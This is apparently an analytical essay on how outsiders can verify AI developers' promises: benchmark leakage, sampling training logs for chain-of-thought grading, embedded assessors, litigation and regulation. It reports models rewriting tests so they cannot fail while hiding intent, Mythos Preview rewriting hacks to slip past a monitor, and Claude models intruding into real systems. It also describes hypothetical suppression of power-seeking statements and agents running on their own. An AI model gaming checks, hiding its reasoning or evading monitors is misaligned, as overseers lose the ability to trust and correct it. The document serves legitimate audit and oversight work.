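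Epoch held back the solutions to about 50 problems to check for overfitting. This is a sensible precaution, but the check has low statistical power. If a model scored 25% on the 50 protected problems, it would have to score more than 20 points higher on the other 250 for a test with a 1% false positive rate to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller benefit from training on the solutions would probably go unnoticed, and the verbal promise would be the only protection against it.

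Even if the developer has no stake in the test, running it on a closed model reveals the questions, because the model runs on the developer's computers and every question arrives there as readable text. The developer does not receive the answers, but its staff or its models can often work them out. Each use of the test therefore makes the next result a little less trustworthy. Testers can avoid this problem with open-weight models by running them on their own machines.

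The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, deals with this by keeping several sets of tasks. Anyone can download the public set. The foundation uses a semi-private set to test commercial models and shows a fully private set only to a few trusted parties for its competition. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the private set as "theoretically free from leakage". The foundation acknowledges in its policy that the semi-private tasks may leak over time, because it sends them to outside companies. It requires every provider it tests to agree to zero data retention, meaning they keep no copy of the questions or answers. It also releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year.

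ARC Prize also monitors the gap between a model's scores on the public and semi-private tasks. Contamination of the public tasks would widen the usual gap, while a leak of the semi-private tasks could narrow it. If a developer trained on both sets, the two effects could cancel out. For open-source submissions, ARC Prize accepts a new score only if the two results are within 10 percentage points of each other on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The limits differ because the public and semi-private sets are closer in difficulty in some versions of the benchmark than in others.

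The 3-point limit is strict for tests of this size. The public ARC-AGI-2 set has 120 tasks. If the semi-private set has the same number and a model solves 90% of such tasks on average, chance alone would put the two scores more than 3 points apart in over 40% of cases. The check is also weak near the top of the scale, where a leak can hardly raise the score. ARC Prize's *Results*, for example, shows ten entries with exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1.

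### ARC Prize and Anthropic's retention terms

In June 2026 the zero-retention rule conflicted with a developer's safety policy. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it required all users to let the company keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days. Anthropic told customers who previously had zero retention that it made the change because its models had become much more capable. Keeping records lets the company look for malicious use more thoroughly than it could if it deleted everything immediately.

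ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions. Some other evaluators also withheld their private prompts. ARC Prize's refusal left the public without an independent ARC-AGI score for a leading model. If ARC Prize had gone ahead, it would have had to trust that nobody at Anthropic would use the stored questions during those 30 days, and people could have doubted every later Claude score on the same tasks for the same reason.

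Anthropic later relaxed the terms. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported new safeguards for business customers. Anthropic said these could give protection equivalent to zero retention while still letting the company police misuse. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists zero retention and these safeguards together in its terms for Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and the company has told some organisations that they may use Fable with zero retention.

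ARC Prize now lists verified scores for all three models. Fable 5 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, and has no result for ARC-AGI-3. Fable 5.2 scored 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3. The Fable 5 entry is dated 9 June, but that appears to be the model's release date, so the test was probably run later. Since ARC Prize requires zero retention from every provider, it most likely ran the tests under an exemption from the 30-day rule.

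Under the settlement, ARC Prize must still trust a negative claim, that Anthropic did not keep the test questions, because it cannot inspect Anthropic's servers. If ARC Prize catches a violation, its policy allows it to remove the scores, announce the removal and bar the company from future tests. Those penalties give a developer a reason to keep its word, but they depend on someone noticing the breach. Encrypted or attested testing could reduce the need for trust by letting a tester run a closed model without revealing the questions to its developer.

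## Draw samples from the training records

Unlike ARC Prize, an auditor with contractual or legal access to a developer's logs, training data and grader inputs can check a negative claim against records the company made at the time. A large training run produces far more records than anyone could read, so the auditor reads a random sample and calculates how common violations could be without any appearing in it.

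The promise not to grade chains of thought is a useful example. OpenAI and Anthropic both meant to keep their models' reasoning from the programs that scored the models, but both later found that those programs had received some of it.

### Why developers keep graders away from the reasoning

The usual reason comes from an experiment in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). While training a reasoning model on coding tasks, OpenAI had another model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning model's chains of thought and flag plans to cheat. These often spelled out such plans, for instance that the model could make the software skip every test.

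The researchers then lowered the reward whenever GPT-4o flagged a chain of thought. The model cheated less, but GPT-4o caught almost none of the cheating that remained. In one example, the model began its reasoning by noting that nothing was problematic, then rewrote a test so that it could not fail. GPT-4o read only the reasoning in this part of the experiment, which made cheating easier to hide than if GPT-4o had also read the code. OpenAI recommended against strong pressure on chains of thought. It advised extreme caution even with light pressure, because developers would struggle to tell when a model had begun to hide its intent.

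The same thing can happen by accident if a grader receives the reasoning along with the answer and marks down answers whose reasoning looks bad.

### Calculate what a clean sample rules out

Reinforcement learning consists of episodes, each of which is one attempt at a task. A useful record of an episode contains the task, the chain of thought, the answer, the exact text the grader received and the score. To check the promise, the auditor takes these steps:

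1. Define the full set of records: every episode, in every run, that changed the model's weights during the period of the claim.
2. Compare the number of records with a separate count, such as the number of training steps multiplied by the episodes per step.
3. Have the developer fix a numbered list, and only then draw numbers at random, so that nobody can tidy up the chosen records beforehand.
4. Read what the grader received in each chosen episode. The settings file shows only what the developer meant it to receive.

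If a share f of the records contains a violation, each draw misses it with probability 1 − f. The probability that n draws all miss is:

Pr(clean sample) = (1 − f)^n

If graders received the chain of thought in 8% of episodes, a random sample of 100 episodes would miss this with probability 0.92^100, or about once in 4,000 tries. If they received it in only 0.01% of episodes, a sample of that size would catch it about 1% of the time. The total number of episodes hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample, and a sample of 100 is about as informative for a billion episodes as for a million.

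An auditor who has found nothing needs to know how large f could still be. Setting the probability of a clean sample to 5% and solving for f gives:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded up. The 95% upper limit on the share of violations is therefore about 3% after a clean sample of 100 records and about 0.1% after a clean sample of 3,000. If 3% or more of the records were violations, a sample of 100 would be clean at most 5% of the time. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that the share is below 3%, because that probability also depends on how suspicious the auditor was before sampling.

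An auditor who checks 100 episodes and finds none in which a grader received a chain of thought can therefore conclude only that this happened in fewer than about 3% of episodes, not that it never happened. A developer that wants an auditor to confirm its claim should state the maximum share of episodes in which graders received a chain of thought.

### What Anthropic found in its own runs

Redwood Research counts three occasions on which Anthropic exposed its models' reasoning to graders. Anthropic seems not to have decided whether it wanted to avoid this with Claude Opus 4. A technical error during the training of Claude Opus 4.6 exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of episodes, mostly near the end.

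Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) describes the largest exposure. Another error gave the reward code, the software that computes the score, access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected episodes all involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, or a small set of science and engineering problems. In some cases the reward code included preference models, which are trained to judge which answers are better, so the reasoning could have influenced the score. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Anthropic did not say in what share of their episodes.

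In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) revised the estimates and added later models. The table shows the new shares, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, and the chance that a random sample would include at least one exposed episode.

| Model | Share of episodes exposed | Chance of detection, 100 draws | Chance of detection, 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% | 86% |
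| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% | 93% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% | Over 99.9% |

The figure for Mythos Preview fell from 8% to 5.1%. The August estimate counts only exposed episodes that Anthropic trained on, which may explain the difference.

Before these revisions, Redwood Research argued that reading the exact grader inputs of 100 random episodes would probably have revealed the 8% fault. It thought one person should have been able to notice the problem in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 in a few hours. The argument still holds for Mythos Preview. But if only 0.2% of the Opus 4.6 episodes were affected, 100 draws would have missed the fault about four times in five, and a 95% chance of catching it would have required about 1,500.

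Anthropic admits that it previously thought it had removed almost all the leaks, but then found more. According to a news report carried by Webull, the 2.7% is a lower bound, and new controls are meant to bring the share below 0.1%.

By the 3/n rule, an auditor could confirm that target by drawing 3,000 episodes and finding none exposed. But a developer could meet the target and still fail this test. If the true share were 0.05%, half the limit, all 3,000 draws would be clean only 22% of the time. With 20,000 draws, the auditor could allow up to 12 exposed episodes. A developer at 0.05% would then pass about 79% of the time, and one at 0.1% only about 4%.

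### Sample every environment and every stage

Faults of this kind cluster because the mistake is usually in an environment, the program that sets a group of tasks and scores the answers. Redwood Research guesses that many teams at Anthropic were building environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking that all of them hid the reasoning.

Auditors can take advantage of the clustering by sampling from every environment. Suppose a developer has 1,000 environments, and one of them, which supplies 0.01% of all episodes, always shows the grader the chain of thought. Drawing 3,000 episodes at random from the whole run would catch the fault 26% of the time. Drawing three from each environment takes the same effort and always catches it. The gain is smaller if the fault is intermittent. If it affects one in ten of that environment's episodes, three draws catch it only 27% of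 the time. To estimate the share of all episodes affected from such a sample, the auditor has to weight each environment by its number of episodes.

It also helps to sample different stages of training separately. The earlier fault in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so a uniform sample would have needed at least 30,000 draws for a 95% chance of catching it. Suppose the share was exactly 0.01% and every affected episode fell in the last 1% of training. The share within that stretch would then be 1%, and 300 draws from it would give the same chance. Redwood Research suggests concentrating some audits on the parts of training that most influence the final model, which may include the end of a run.

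### Change the reasoning and see whether the reward moves

The grader's input shows whether the grader received the reasoning, but not whether the reasoning affected the score, because reward code may receive the whole transcript and use only the final answer. If the log stores a tidied version of the input, it could also omit reasoning that the grader did receive and use.

Redwood Research proposes a test that avoids both problems. The auditor picks random episodes, changes only the chain of thought and reruns the reward code. If the code always gives the same score to the same input, any change in the score proves that the reasoning affects the reward.

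A grader that is itself a language model may score the same answer differently each time, so the auditor has to measure that variation first. Suppose repeated scores on a ten-point scale have a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and the average difference over 400 episodes has a standard error of 1.41/√400, or 0.07. If the altered reasoning shifts scores by 0.2 points on average, which is almost three standard errors, the shift is easy to detect. Detecting a shift of 0.01 points as easily would take 400 times as many episodes, or 160,000. Increases in some episodes can also cancel decreases in others, so the auditor should examine each environment separately and compare the spread of the differences as well as their average.

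The result also depends on which alteration the auditor makes. A grader might give nearly the same score after a paraphrase but a very different one after a confession, so the auditor should insert the kinds of statement that the promise is meant to protect, such as a plan to cheat on the task. The test also has to use the reward code from the time of the run, and the auditor needs some proof that the developer supplied that version.

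### OpenAI's promise and the scan that disproved it

In March 2026, Korbak, Carroll and Baker of OpenAI described the company's "ongoing commitment" not to apply optimisation pressure directly to the chains of thought of its frontier reasoning models. They said OpenAI would regularly report a new measure of how well models can control their reasoning, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. In May, OpenAI disclosed that graders had been able to read chains of thought during part of the reinforcement learning for several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of that model's episodes.

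Nothing suggests that the three researchers knew about the exposure. OpenAI discovered it only after building a system to detect this kind of training automatically and running it on past runs. Outsiders had also believed the promise. In its post about Anthropic's errors, Redwood Research had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its chains of thought free of such pressure, noting that OpenAI's models seemed quite willing to describe their intent to misbehave and that staff were reportedly working hard to protect the reasoning. Both observations may have been accurate even though graders were reading some of the reasoning.

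A developer can therefore break a promise without knowing it, so a verifier needs the records even if the staff act in good faith and the model gives honest answers. The verifier should ask when the developer last checked that it had kept the promise, which training runs the check covered and what share of violations it would have caught.

An automated scan can cover every record, so its result doesn't depend on which records are sampled. But it can still miss violations, and an auditor can estimate how often by adding known violations to the records or checking a sample of the episodes the scan cleared. Anthropic ran a similar test on a key component of the system it uses to spot reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. The *Alignment Risk Update* reports that the component flagged about 90% of a set of realistic hacks often enough to count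 as a severe issue. When Anthropic let Mythos Preview see the monitor's reasoning and rewrite transcripts of the detected hacks over as many as ten rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold. These figures are for reward hacking, so a scan for exposed reasoning would need its own test.

### How much harm the exposure did

OpenAI concluded that the exposure probably had little effect on how well overseers can monitor its models. Redwood Research, which saw a draft and persuaded OpenAI to add missing facts, describes three kinds of evidence.

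OpenAI compared graders that could read the reasoning with graders that could not. The two groups agreed with each other about as often as graders without access agreed among themselves when OpenAI slightly changed their instructions. OpenAI also tracked a monitorability score, which measures how well a reader can predict a model's behaviour from its reasoning, and the score stayed fairly constant through the affected stages. It repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but did not do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking. It also deliberately put pressure on chains of thought in experiments, and several properties of the reasoning did not change. All but one of these experiments involved more affected samples than any released model had.

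Redwood Research mostly agrees with the conclusion. It says the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern it had about deploying the models after the news. Its main reservation is that the comparison of graders is too coarse. Graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time anyway, in which case the comparison could not rule out a 1% effect from the reasoning. Redwood Research estimates that the whole run might have used ten trillion tokens. A 1% effect on 1.5% of those would affect 1.5 billion tokens, possibly more than in almost any published experiment on the subject. OpenAI does not publish the true scale because it is commercially sensitive.

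Redwood Research also describes a scenario that fits all the public evidence. Suppose the model mentioned a hidden desire for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered the score only in those. The model might learn to stop mentioning it without changing the rest of its reasoning, so its monitorability score would stay the same. Redwood Research puts the chance that the training suppressed this kind of warning at perhaps 3%. OpenAI staff said they thought the scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

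An auditor with the records could test it. The mentions would appear in 0.1% of the 1.5% of episodes that were affected, or 15 in every million episodes overall. (Redwood Research's post gives a figure ten times too high.) A random sample of the whole run would need about 200,000 episodes for a 95% chance of including a mention. But OpenAI's scan has already identified the affected episodes, and a sample of 3,000 from those would give the same chance. The auditor should draw them from early in the affected stage, before the model could have learned to stop making such mentions.

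Without that access, the verdict depends on trusting OpenAI. Redwood Research writes that the post would be "absolutely not convincing" to a reader who assumed OpenAI had selected its evidence to reassure people.

According to thezvi, Anthropic believes the exposure substantially damaged the monitorability of Mythos Preview's reasoning, and cites SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret task unnoticed. In the April report, Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. Mythos Preview was also much more capable than those models, so the comparison alone cannot show how much of the rise came from the exposure.

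Even a developer that kept the promise perfectly could end up with a model whose reasoning is hard to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning and training on model-written data can both increase a model's control over its chain of thought. Anthropic disclosed that it selected some of Mythos Preview's fine-tuning data, which came from earlier models, using filters that had access to the reasoning. An audit of grader inputs during reinforcement learning would not detect this, because the filters are not graders.

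### Missing records and rare violations

Like sampling a list of datasets, sampling training records cannot reveal a run that the developer left out. It also cannot reveal violations in episodes for which the software never saved what the grader received. An auditor can detect missing records by comparing the number of records with the number of training steps, but only if the auditor has the step count for every run.

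Honest developers also leave records off the list by mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models broke into real third-party systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have had internet access, and found three incidents. It noticed that it had left out a set of transcripts only while gathering files for the outside evaluator METR. These contained a fourth incident, which Anthropic could not have found by rereading the original 141,000.

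Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. If each incident had left a single transcript, an auditor drawing at random would have had to read more than half of the 481 million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. For violations this rare, the auditor has to rely on a scan of everything and on a measurement of how often that scan misses violations.

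## Get access through auditors, courts and law

An auditor needs access to a developer's records to sample or scan them. Some developers grant it voluntarily. Otherwise, a court can order access during a lawsuit, or a law can require it.

| Route | Who decides what the outsider sees | What the outsider can publish | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary review | The developer, by contract | Findings, usually after the developer removes confidential details | Anything outside the agreed scope |
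| Lawsuit | A judge, after hearing both sides | Only what reaches the public court file | Anything irrelevant to the legal claims |
| Law or regulator | The statute and the agency | Whatever the statute allows | Promises that no legal duty covers |

### Statements that METR asked OpenAI to confirm

METR, a nonprofit research group, tests whether AI models could escape human control. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR measured the model's abilities and used AI to search the model's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately underperforming. Both results could have been wrong if OpenAI had trained the model to hide its abilities or intentions. METR therefore sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of statements about the model to confirm. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) states that OpenAI's answers increased METR's confidence in its results.

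The public cannot read the exact questions. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that METR had redacted the checklist's specific language and some details, and that no redaction affected its conclusions. Without the wording, a reader cannot tell whether "training" in a given answer covered every stage or only the last one.

For a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR published a summary of OpenAI's assurances. It wrote that it had not independently verified them and assumed they were true. Its own tests did bear on some of them:

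| What OpenAI told METR | What METR could test | What METR took on trust |
|---|---|---|
| It had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities | Scores fitted the trend from earlier models, and the reasoning contained no sign of deliberate underperformance | What happened in training |
| It had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | Only the finished reasoning, which is no record of how OpenAI trained it | Nearly the whole answer |
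| It had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically | Two other ways of running the model, both of which seemed to do worse | Whether OpenAI had techniques METR had not heard of |
| It knew of no evidence that would directly contradict METR's core results | Benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied | Results that OpenAI did not supply |
| It did not rely on the model for critical safety work | Nothing | The whole answer |

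The second answer is a negative claim about training, and METR could do little to check it. OpenAI later discovered that graders had read the reasoning of several models, which shows how a company could give such an answer sincerely and be wrong.

Financial auditors also collect written statements from a client's management to supplement their own tests. A checklist is useful in the same limited way. It commits a company to specific answers, so a later contradiction is easier to prove. The checklist would be more useful if METR also asked OpenAI how it had checked each answer.

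In early 2026 METR extended the method to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to URIBurner's summary of the exercise, *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), each company shared its most capable internal model and answered detailed questions about the model's abilities, how staff used AI and how the company monitored it. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running on their own without people knowing.

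According to URIBurner's summary, any company could have withdrawn silently, and METR would then have treated it as never having taken part. This term makes clean results weaker evidence, because companies with bad results can disappear from the report, and those that remain will probably look better than the industry as a whole.

OpenAI updated its answers when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR counted OpenAI's policy of not training against the chain of thought as a good sign. But it wrote that an ordinary pre-release test cannot establish whether models are merely learning to evade OpenAI's monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

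### How a reviewer words limited confidence

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic claimed that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, which is when a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, working only from Anthropic's internal version of the report.

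Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

A company could truthfully summarise all this as "METR agrees that the risk is low" and leave out the judgement about detection, which describes the review's power in ordinary words. A reviewer checking a claim that a developer did not train on certain books could report the same points separately: the developer probably did not train on them, the main evidence for this is its list of datasets, and the review would probably have missed the books if they were there.

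Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that they made minor edits after its feedback but changed no conclusions. They also disclosed that examples missing from the public version of Anthropic's report had made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore know that these examples count against the monitoring, even though they cannot inspect them.

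METR had far more internal data for a second review in November, which covered the risk that AI would speed up AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Any reviewer who accepts redactions should insist on that right, since readers may otherwise be unable to tell a redacted report from a complete one.

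### The argument over publication

Both companies had promised more independence than these contracts gave. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

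The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to rivals. Negotiators discussed having company staff watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. A separate source told Reuters that the information a reviewer needs to explain a risk can be something the company considers a crucial secret. This conflict is sharpest for claims about training, because the evidence is the data, rewards and code that a competitor would most like to see.

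*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) includes the companies' replies. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications, but that it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms until they were familiar with its models. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said it usually removes confidential information and lets reviewers disclose any large cuts.

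Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced broader terms for METR. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic gave up any veto over publication of METR's risk analysis.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix findings before publication. A delay makes sense for a security hole that attackers could exploit, but less sense for a broken promise about training, because the company can't change what it has already done. The time would be better used to preserve the logs.

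### Assessors inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four groups that would work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes Transluce's contract with OpenAI in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can use a few models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and read their raw chains of thought. They can also review selected alignment tests, documents on the safety case and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. OpenAI approves each staff member and decides on requests for more access. It can ask for redactions, and Transluce cannot publish results about unreleased models.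 An unredacted report goes to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know what a clean result does not cover. If OpenAI chooses the transcripts, the auditor cannot use the calculations for random samples, however many transcripts there are.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that when an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, and said that employees help outsiders notice what they are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships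 over time. An employee who suspects a violation may be unwilling to tell the assessors if OpenAI must be involved, which leaves whistleblowing as the alternative.

Apollo Research planned to send six people for four months. Its earlier post, *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), lists four claims that a developer must be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the means of aligning or controlling it. Two are negative: that training did not give the model an incentive to subvert, and that the model never attempted subversion while staff were using it.

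In December the dispute over scope became public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the full assessment to be "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" OpenAI had intended to give, and was disappointed that Apollo had spoken out while talks continued (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). Nightingale sided with Apollo and called the access insufficient to assess the claims within Apollo's scope.

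OpenAI had promised access to "selected" models and checkpoints and "relevant" training data. Those words can be read narrowly, although Apollo evidently did not expect a reading this narrow. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. A verifier in Apollo's position should make sure the contract lists the runs, stages and record types before starting.

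A clean result is weak evidence when the assessor can examine only a small part of a model's training. Suppose training has ten parts, a violation is equally likely in each, and the assessor would catch 95% of violations in the one part it can examine. Its chance of catching a violation anywhere in training is then 9.5%. If we initially put the probability of a violation at 20% and the false positive rate is 1%, finding nothing lowers that probability only to 18.6%.

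Short pilots also miss later changes, since developers keep training models after the assessors leave. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. It also argues that working on site allows assessors deeper access under stronger security controls, which partly addresses the companies' worry about leaks.

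### What courts can order

A developer that is sued cannot decide alone what outsiders may examine. In US lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant evidence during a stage called discovery, and a judge settles disputes about what is relevant. A plaintiff generally needs only a plausible claim to reach discovery, so membership tests or extracted passages may be enough to get access to the developer's records even if they could not prove the case.

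In *The New York Times v. OpenAI*, a copyright case, OpenAI let the newspapers' lawyers and experts search its training data on two virtual machines (separate computing environments) that it hosted. In November 2024, the newspapers told the court that they had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of that month, and that OpenAI engineers had then erased their programs and search results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names, so the newspapers could not use it to show where their articles appeared.

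The newspapers said they had no reason to think this was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested, and said there was no reason to believe any files were lost. Either way, the inspectors kept their working notes on a computer that the defendant controlled. An inspection order should let them back up their search programs and results somewhere else.

Authors who sued OpenAI in California agreed to tighter conditions. They could inspect the data in a secure room at the company's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection, and could take only limited notes. Such rules protect trade secrets fairly well, but they slow the search and favour plaintiffs who can pay experts to inspect the data in person. The New York Times Company reported spending $10.8 million in 2024 on litigation over generative AI. That covers far more than inspecting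 data, but most authors could not afford this route.

*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by book authors, shows what company records can reveal. Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling describes how Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites, and later bought and scanned printed books. Alsup ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 works. There were far fewer works than copies because of duplicates and the conditions for joining the class.

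Testing a finished model could not have established most of this. Alsup found that Anthropic had kept some pirated copies even after deciding not to train on them, and those copies would have left no trace in any model. The wording of a promise also matters, because a company can truthfully say "We did not train on this book" even if it downloaded the book illegally and stored it for years.

Outsiders can use a lawsuit to investigate only questions that are relevant to the legal claims. For example, a copyright plaintiff is unlikely to obtain grader inputs to check a promise about chains of thought. Protective orders keep much of the evidence from the public, and a settlement usually ends the search for evidence before a court has ruled on everything in the records.

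### Audits that laws and pledges require

Under the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can demand a model's technical documentation without suing, along with any other information it needs to assess whether the provider has complied with the Act. If that is not enough, it can evaluate the model, including through its source code, or appoint independent experts to do so. It has been able to use these powers since 2 August 2026.

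The Act's fines also apply to a provider that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A provider that falsely denies a training practice in such an answer can therefore be fined, even if the practice was lawful. But the Office can ask only about duties in the Act. These include the training data summary and, for providers of the riskiest general-purpose models, adversarial testing, which has been required since August 2025 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). The Act has no rule against grading chains of thought, so the Office would need to tie a question about that to a broader duty, such as managing systemic risk.

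Illinois will go further on audits. Its law SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. How much the audits will help with a particular promise depends on their scope. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own safety policy has no reason to search the company's training data for a publisher's books, unless the policy mentions them.

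Companies have also promised the US government that they will be audited. On 29 September 2026, developers signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose auditors before those standards exist.

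Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presents its four embedded assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. He finds this plausible, but says the programme falls short of Altman's earlier promise of employee-like access.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

A report's value depends on how much work the auditor did, and financial auditors have standard terms for this. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives a positive opinion, for instance that the accounts are fairly presented. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest the statement was wrong.

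With that second formula, the auditor reports finding no violation but doesn't say how likely the audit was to find one. Auditing standards do not attach a probability to either level, but invented figures show how much the two can differ. If the fuller audit would detect 95% of violations and the lighter one 50%, each with a 1% false positive rate, a clean report would reduce a 20% suspicion to about 1% after the fuller audit and 11% after the lighter one.

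The four levels that Brundage and colleagues propose for AI audits do not match these terms exactly. The lowest, at which auditors largely accept the company's statements, most resembles limited assurance. Reasonable assurance in a financial audit covers material misstatements caused by fraud as well as error. The second AI level does not meet that standard because it assumes that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. The third comes closest to reasonable assurance, but Brundage and colleagues thought it would be very difficult at best to achieve in 2026.

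Even reasonable assurance covers only material errors, which are those large enough to affect the decisions of someone relying on the accounts. A developer's promise needs a similar limit, such as a maximum share of episodes in which graders received the reasoning.

Financial auditors must also qualify their opinion, or decline to give one, if a client withholds evidence they need. A similar rule for AI audits would have given Apollo a standard response to a narrow scope and given OpenAI a reason to allow a wider one.

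### Who pays, and who answers for a mistake

Most voluntary reviewers depend on the developer for future access, even when they take no money. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies equipment and workspace. Anthropic's first embedded evaluators come from Accenture, a consultancy. Constantin reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture at least $1 billion over five years and that Accenture is the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic wrote that the money should come from pooled or government funds and it was paying because neither existed yet.

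A pooled fund would remove the direct payment, but the developer could still choose the auditor. A regulator could make that choice instead, which would solve the problem if the regulator is independent. *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026) reports that officials at the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Nonprofits face suspicion too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) notes that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good and has long focused on AI risk. Shared beliefs about AI risk do not give an evaluator a reason to hide a violation, but a developer could use them to dismiss a report it dislikes.

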